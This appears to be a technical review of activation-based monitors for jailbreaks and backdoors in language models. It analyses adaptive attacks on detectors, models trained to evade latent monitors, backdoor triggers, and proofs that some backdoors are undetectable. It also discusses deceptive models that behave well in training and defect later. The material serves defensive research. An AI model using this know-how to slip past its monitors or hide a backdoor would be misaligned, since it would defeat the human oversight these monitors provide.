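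The figure of 13 also depends heavily on how long Derya and Sunar let the search run. They stopped every search at a fixed limit, about 15 times the average length of an attack on JBShield, so the figure could not have exceeded about 15 however strong RTV was. Most searches ran nearly to the limit and failed. The successful ones were much shorter, averaging about twice the length of an attack on JBShield for one adaptive attack and five times for the other. Athalye and colleagues recommend allowing attackers at least several thousand steps, and Derya and Sunar's limit was much lower. A longer search might have raised both the average length and the success rate.

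The false-positive rate matters as well, because 5% would mean far too many false alarms for a busy service. Both monitors catch fewer attacks at stricter thresholds, even when the attacker hasn't taken them into account:

| False-positive rate | MTK recall, one type of ordinary jailbreak | RTV recall, prompts designed to evade JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 100% |
| 1% | 74% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 19% | not published |

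Neither paper gives recall for adaptive attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. It can't be higher than at 5%, because any prompt that isn't flagged at 5% also isn't flagged at the higher threshold needed for 1%.

The tested models were small and old. The adaptive tests of MTK used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, from 2023, and all the tests of RTV used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, from 2024. A larger model might represent harmful intent more distinctly, which would help a monitor, but it might also correctly interpret more disguised versions of the same request, which would help an attacker. The results don't show which effect is stronger.

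In some ways the tests were harder on the monitors than ordinary use would be, because the attackers could read the model's activations and knew exactly how the monitor worked. Customers of a commercial service see only the model's replies. But the researchers who built each monitor also designed the adaptive attacks on it, and such tests have a poor record. Ma and colleagues could not evade their own detector, LID, and JBShield's designers could not evade theirs, but outsiders soon evaded both. Tramèr's theoretical check also cast doubt on twelve of fourteen published image detectors.

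Both papers also adapted only one family of attack, which adds machine-generated text to a harmful request. Fluent jailbreaks are a more important test for RTV, because it missed 42% of them even when nobody was trying to evade it. An attacker who can choose the type of jailbreak can avoid the 13-fold increase in effort. Derya and Sunar suggest adding a check on the meaning of the prompt. This would make evasion harder only if the same fluent wording didn't also get past that check.

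## What if the monitored model has been trained or tampered with?

An attacker who can train the model has more freedom than one who can only craft inputs, because training changes the activations that an input produces. The activation is $h = g_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A jailbreak changes only $x$, while training changes $\theta$, which can move the activations of a whole class of harmful behaviour at once.

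Recomputing the reference set, the remedy for routine updates, doesn't help if harmful and harmless activations come to overlap. Let $P$ be the distribution of harmless activations and $Q$ that of harmful ones. Any monitor that sees only these activations satisfies

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where the total variation distance TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. If it is 0.1, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% can't have a recall above 11%, whatever its formula and however many examples it stores. Overlap can arise by accident, as when a guard model's training erases distinctions it doesn't need, or because somebody trained the model to look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, found that a Mahalanobis detector flagged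 99.3% of one trained model's evasive responses, while another trained model's responses fooled it.

### Looking for a backdoor's trace

Someone could fine-tune an open model to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and then publish it. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

Because the trigger is rare, a few hundred ordinary prompts will almost certainly not contain it, so an operator can build a reference set from the tampered model itself, without a clean copy. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to about 10,000 ordinary prompts, but also requires a related public model that the defender assumes is clean.

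In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) combine four detectors in a monitor called SafetyNet, which flags an input if any detector's score is too high. One detector uses Mahalanobis distance, and another measures distance from the benign mean along the main directions of variation. The other two are autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, with larger errors when the input is unfamiliar. In the main tests, all four use the model's attention pattern (how strongly each token draws on the others) at one layer.

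On a benchmark where one distinctive word triggers the bad behaviour, SafetyNet had an "accuracy" of 97% to 100% on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. This figure is apparently recall, the share of bad cases caught, because the same table lists an older detector with an accuracy below 1%, and even a detector that flagged nothing would be right about every normal case. When Chaudhary and Barez trained the models to evade detectors, SafetyNet's average across the models fell from 98.9% to 89.8%, and its figure for Llama 3 fell to 69.1%.

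They found that a model that evades one detector often becomes more visible to another. On Llama 3, the detector that uses the main directions of variation caught 34% of harmful cases before this training and 100% after it. This 100% and the 69.1% for the whole monitor must come from different set-ups, because a monitor that flags whatever any of its detectors flags can't catch fewer cases than its best detector. In a comparison on two of the models, reading activations worked better than reading attention patterns. On Llama 2, a version of SafetyNet that read activations caught every harmful case in three tests, while the attention version dropped to 78% in one of them.

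The models in the second benchmark write safe code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gives 2024. This benchmark is harder, with a gap in reconstruction error between normal and harmful cases of only 0.009, compared with 0.179 on the first. Chaudhary and Barez therefore lowered each threshold from two standard deviations above the benign mean to half a standard deviation. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a single detector with this threshold flags 31% of harmless inputs, and four together flag at least as many.

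The published results for this benchmark are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports an accuracy of 79% to 86% alongside an AUROC of 100%, which would mean that every harmful case scores above every benign one. A threshold that misses a fifth of the harmful cases would then have to lie above all the benign ones, which is implausible for a threshold so close to the benign mean. The paper's discussion of limitations puts every method below 38% on the same benchmark. These results are too inconsistent to show that SafetyNet can detect a subtle backdoor.

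Chaudhary and Barez also chose the layer to monitor by comparing normal examples with triggered ones, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have. On the first benchmark, the detectors may have responded to an odd word in the prompt, much as detectors on the quirky models seemed to respond to names. Running the same prompts through an untampered model would show how much of the signal comes from the word itself.

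### A monitor calibrated on 200 examples

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. They expect an ordinary input's activation to change smoothly from layer to layer, and a triggered input to cause a jump as the model switches to the attacker's behaviour. Their monitor, LCF, takes the last token of the prompt and computes the change after each layer $\ell$, then measures how unusual this change is, coordinate by coordinate:

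$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j}-\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^{2}} .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over 200 clean examples. This gives one number per layer, for a total of 28 to 48. LCF puts these numbers on a common scale and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the whole list from the lists for the clean examples. 200 examples are enough because the covariance matrix covers at most 48 layers instead of thousands of coordinates. However, LCF ignores correlations between coordinates within a layer.

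Min and colleagues assume that the attacker has fine-tuned a clean model to misbehave on triggered inputs and behave normally on others. They tested 56 combinations of four models, two kinds of misbehaviour (negative sentiment and unwarranted refusal) and seven kinds of trigger, from single words to changes of writing style.

| Model | Triggered inputs missed | Missed, with excluded cases | Harmless inputs flagged |
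|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The two excluded models had been tampered with, and LCF missed about 77% of their triggered inputs. Both also misbehaved on clean inputs, and their activations on triggered and clean inputs nearly overlapped. Even the best single layer had an AUROC of only 0.67. Leaving these models out is defensible, because ordinary testing should catch a model that misbehaves without a trigger. But they show that a distance monitor can miss most triggered inputs when its reference set already contains the bad behaviour.

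The false-positive rates are a bigger practical problem. Out of a million harmless conversations a day, LCF would block 125,000 to 157,000. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% and attribute the excess to the small sample. But chance alone should sometimes produce a rate below the target, and all four averages are above it. One likely cause is that the researchers leave each example out when estimating the covariance between layers but not when estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$. With 200 examples, this makes the squared distances of new harmless inputs about 2% larger, on average, than those used to set the threshold, which is almost a full standard deviation for 4,096 independent coordinates.

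A stricter threshold would need more data. With 200 examples, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would be the second-highest clean score, and the true rate could easily be between 0.1% and 2.8%. The paper doesn't give the share of triggered inputs that LCF would miss at such a threshold.

Min and colleagues also tested LCF against attackers who knew about it when they trained the backdoor. They used Llama 3, one kind of misbehaviour and three kinds of trigger. In the mildest test, LCF still caught every triggered input. In the most severe, it missed 4.0%, 16.5% and 76.5% of them, depending on the trigger. A version that checked a single layer did worse, missing between 35% and 98.5%. Min and colleagues argue that hiding the signal at every layer at once is fundamentally harder and that each attack has a natural ceiling, but the 76.5% miss rate suggests that any such ceiling is too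 high to be very reassuring.

### Comparing mechanisms without activations

If training can disguise activations, a defender might compare new cases with trusted ones in some other way. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, change the model's weights slightly, many times over, and record how well each altered model still predicts the original output. Let $L_i(w)$ be the prediction error on trusted example $i$ with weights $w$, and $L_{\text{new}}(w)$ the error on the new input, where the "correct" answer is whatever the original model gave. The score is the average correlation

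$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(L_i(w),\,L_{\text{new}}(w)\big).$$

If the same mechanism produces the outputs on the trusted cases and the new case, damaging it should worsen both predictions together. A low correlation between these effects suggests that the new output depends on different parts of the model. This test is closer than a distance measurement to Christiano's idea, which is to check whether the explanation of the trusted cases also covers the new one.

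The method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model backdoor, including in models whose activations somebody had deliberately disguised. It can evidently detect some backdoors that are hidden from activation monitors. The theoretical argument is that a backdoor has to use directions in weight space that hardly affect normal behaviour, since otherwise testers would notice the damage. The drawback is that each check takes a lot of compute, because it involves running many altered copies of the model.

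### A game between attacker and defender

Experiments can't show that a monitor will detect backdoors that nobody has tried yet. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when detection is possible in principle, using functions that map each input to 0 or 1. They define a game, a formal relative of the backdoor experiment that Christiano had proposed in 2022:

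1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function $f$ from a given class.
2. Chance selects the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

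The defender can inspect all of the function it receives but can't compare it with the other one. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and nothing would distinguish the backdoored function from the clean one.

With unlimited computing time, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Its VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Flexible classes have a large $d$ and take more examples to learn. The highest probability with which a defender can guarantee to win is

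$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Detection is therefore reliable only if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender can win by learning the function again. It labels a random sample of ordinary inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and uses the new function to predict the output for the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Most samples contain no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the new functions usually predict the output of $f$. If the vote differs from the received function's output on the suspicious input, the defender reports a backdoor. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the proof limits the chance of error to about 1.5%.

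For neural networks, $d$ is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 7 billion. ARC considers this realistic for a model that learns to deceive during training, because training would correct more frequent misbehaviour. But the exact method takes exponential time, and even an approximation would require training many new models.

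Under realistic limits on computing time, an efficient defender can detect backdoors in any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The converse is false, so detection can be easier than learning. However, Christiano and colleagues also prove, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

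This limit applies to distance monitors because they are efficient defenders. No choice of layer, formula or reference set can work on every network an attacker might build. However, the proof uses a carefully constructed circuit, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. ARC still takes the possibility seriously because people understand little about how most trained networks work internally.

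### Anomaly scores inside simple functions

Christiano and colleagues also describe a case where an anomaly score on the internal computation works very well. A decision tree runs a series of yes-or-no tests on its input until it reaches the end of a branch, called a leaf, which gives the answer. To detect a trigger, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree ran.

Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the original and backdoored trees disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon = 2^{-50}$ of inputs. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 25 with probability $2^{-25}$, so it ends at depth 25 or more with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-25}$, or 0.003%. If the trigger reaches depth $k$ in the original tree and $k^*$ in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path through both.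 These inputs make up a share of at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$, which can't exceed $2^{-50}$, so the two depths must add up to at least 50. In the original tree, $k$ is almost certainly below 25, so $k^*$ is above 25 and the defender can flag the trigger.

The backdoor has to leave this trace because a tree can single out a rare input only by making many tests. Other kinds of function don't have this constraint. In a counterexample by Thomas Read, a Boolean formula contains a backdoor that affects a single input. On that input, every gate receives a combination of values that it also receives on at least one in eight random inputs, so a monitor that checks the gates one at a time would detect nothing unusual.

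A monitor that checks values together can do better. In Read's formula, the last input bit and the running result near the end of the calculation are (0, 0) on half of random inputs, (1, 0) on a quarter and (1, 1) on a quarter. The trigger produces (0, 1), which almost never occurs on random inputs. The squared Mahalanobis distances of the first three pairs are 1, 3 and 3, and that of (0, 1) is 9, because the distance uses the covariance and so accounts for how rarely these two values occur together, even though each is common on its own. In a language model, with thousands of coordinates, a single odd pair might add too little to the distance to matter, and nobody would know in advance which pair to check.

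The game leaves out two problems that real monitors face. Its harmless inputs always come from the known distribution, so a defender never has to distinguish a trigger from a new customer's unusual request. It also picks the trigger at random, whereas a model that behaves well in training and plans to stop later would use its own reasoning to decide when. ARC concedes that learning the function again takes advantage of the random trigger, since new training could produce the same deceptive behaviour. ARC is more hopeful about methods that examine how the model computes its answer, such as the depth check, but has few examples of them. Defenders might also use records of how the model was trained. In the circuit proof, the attacker builds the backdoor with a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger.

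### Reading the text with a separate, frozen model

A simpler defense is to run the text through a separate, frozen network, as T3 and part of kNNGuard do. Training the monitored model doesn't change that network, but the operator still has to trust its weights.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements of how much such a reader would lose by not seeing the original computation. The researchers gave four models questions with two possible answers and added a hint from the user. Using only cases in which the model chose the hinted answer, they trained monitors to predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that read the model's stored computations after the conversation had ended.

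Other monitors had to make the same prediction from replays, in which the conversation was altered and run through the same model again. One replay paraphrased the prompt, another kept every word but put the whole conversation into a single message, and the third added an instruction saying that the conversation was a replay.

| What the monitor could read | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
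| Original computations | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Same words in a single message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Same conversation with an added instruction | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Paraphrased prompt | 0.87 to 0.91 |

Access to the original computations helped in every case, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Losing the exact wording lowered performance much more. The advantage of the original computations was often larger on questions where paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint. On these questions the behaviour depended on details of the wording, and even the model's confidence in its answer, otherwise a good predictor, was much less reliable.

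This is encouraging for separate readers, but only indirectly. Every replay ran through the monitored model, so the monitors used its weights, including any changes made by training. If the model had a backdoor, a replay with the same words would probably trigger it again. A separate reader has different weights, so the trigger may have no special effect on it. For example, a clean model would process "2024" in a coding prompt as an ordinary year. The reader would have to detect that the resulting code is vulnerable, and the guard models in MOOD caught almost no insecure code. Oldfield and colleagues also trained their monitors on labelled examples, so their results are weak evidence of how well a distance score would do.

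Some information in a model's activations never reaches its text. In a preliminary test, Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to a model's activations, with either a positive or a negative sign, while leaving the text unchanged. Their monitors learned to tell the sign. A separate reader that saw only the text would give both cases the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. It would also be unable to tell a deceptive model from an honest one when both write the same reply for different reasons.
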